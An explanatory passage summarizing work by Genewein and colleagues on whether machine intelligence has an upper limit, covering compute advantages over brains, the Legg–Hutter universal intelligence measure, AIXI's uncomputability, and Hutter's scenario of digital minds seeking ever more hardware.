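### Whether intelligence has an upper limit

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop improving near the human level, at least when many systems work together. More computing lets AI systems read faster, hold more in working memory and run more copies of themselves, none of which a brain can match. Growth could still slow if investment stops rising, high-quality training data runs out, or research gets harder faster than AI can speed it up. They also discuss Neil Lawrence's worry that AI may never need to form deep abstractions. People can take in and communicate information only slowly, which forces them to build compact models of the world. A machine with much faster input and output may lack that pressure.

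There is also a theoretical ceiling. Marcus Hutter, one of the co-authors, devised AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. Hutter and Shane Legg define the intelligence of an agent π as its average performance over all computable tasks:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ),

where *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes task μ, and *V*(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect in that task, on a scale from 0 to 1. Simple tasks count for more. Since the weights add up to no more than 1, no agent can score above 1, and AIXI has the highest score of all.

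No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider every possible program, including those that never stop. Real systems can only approach its score from below. With unlimited resources, they could keep improving on this measure forever, but their gains would add up to less than 1. The score also depends on how tasks are weighted. A task whose shortest description is 100 bits long gets a weight of about 10⁻³⁰, so solving it would barely change the score, even if the task were to cure a disease.

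AIXI would still have to learn about its surroundings from observations, and even unlimited computation can't extract information that those observations don't contain. Some tasks can also be done perfectly with very little computation. In noughts and crosses, for example, a larger computer can't improve a player that is already perfect.

Reaching a ceiling would not necessarily end the demand for hardware. Genewein and colleagues describe a scenario from Hutter's 2012 essay in which digital minds live in a virtual world but still want ever more physical computing resources to support more minds and richer simulations.
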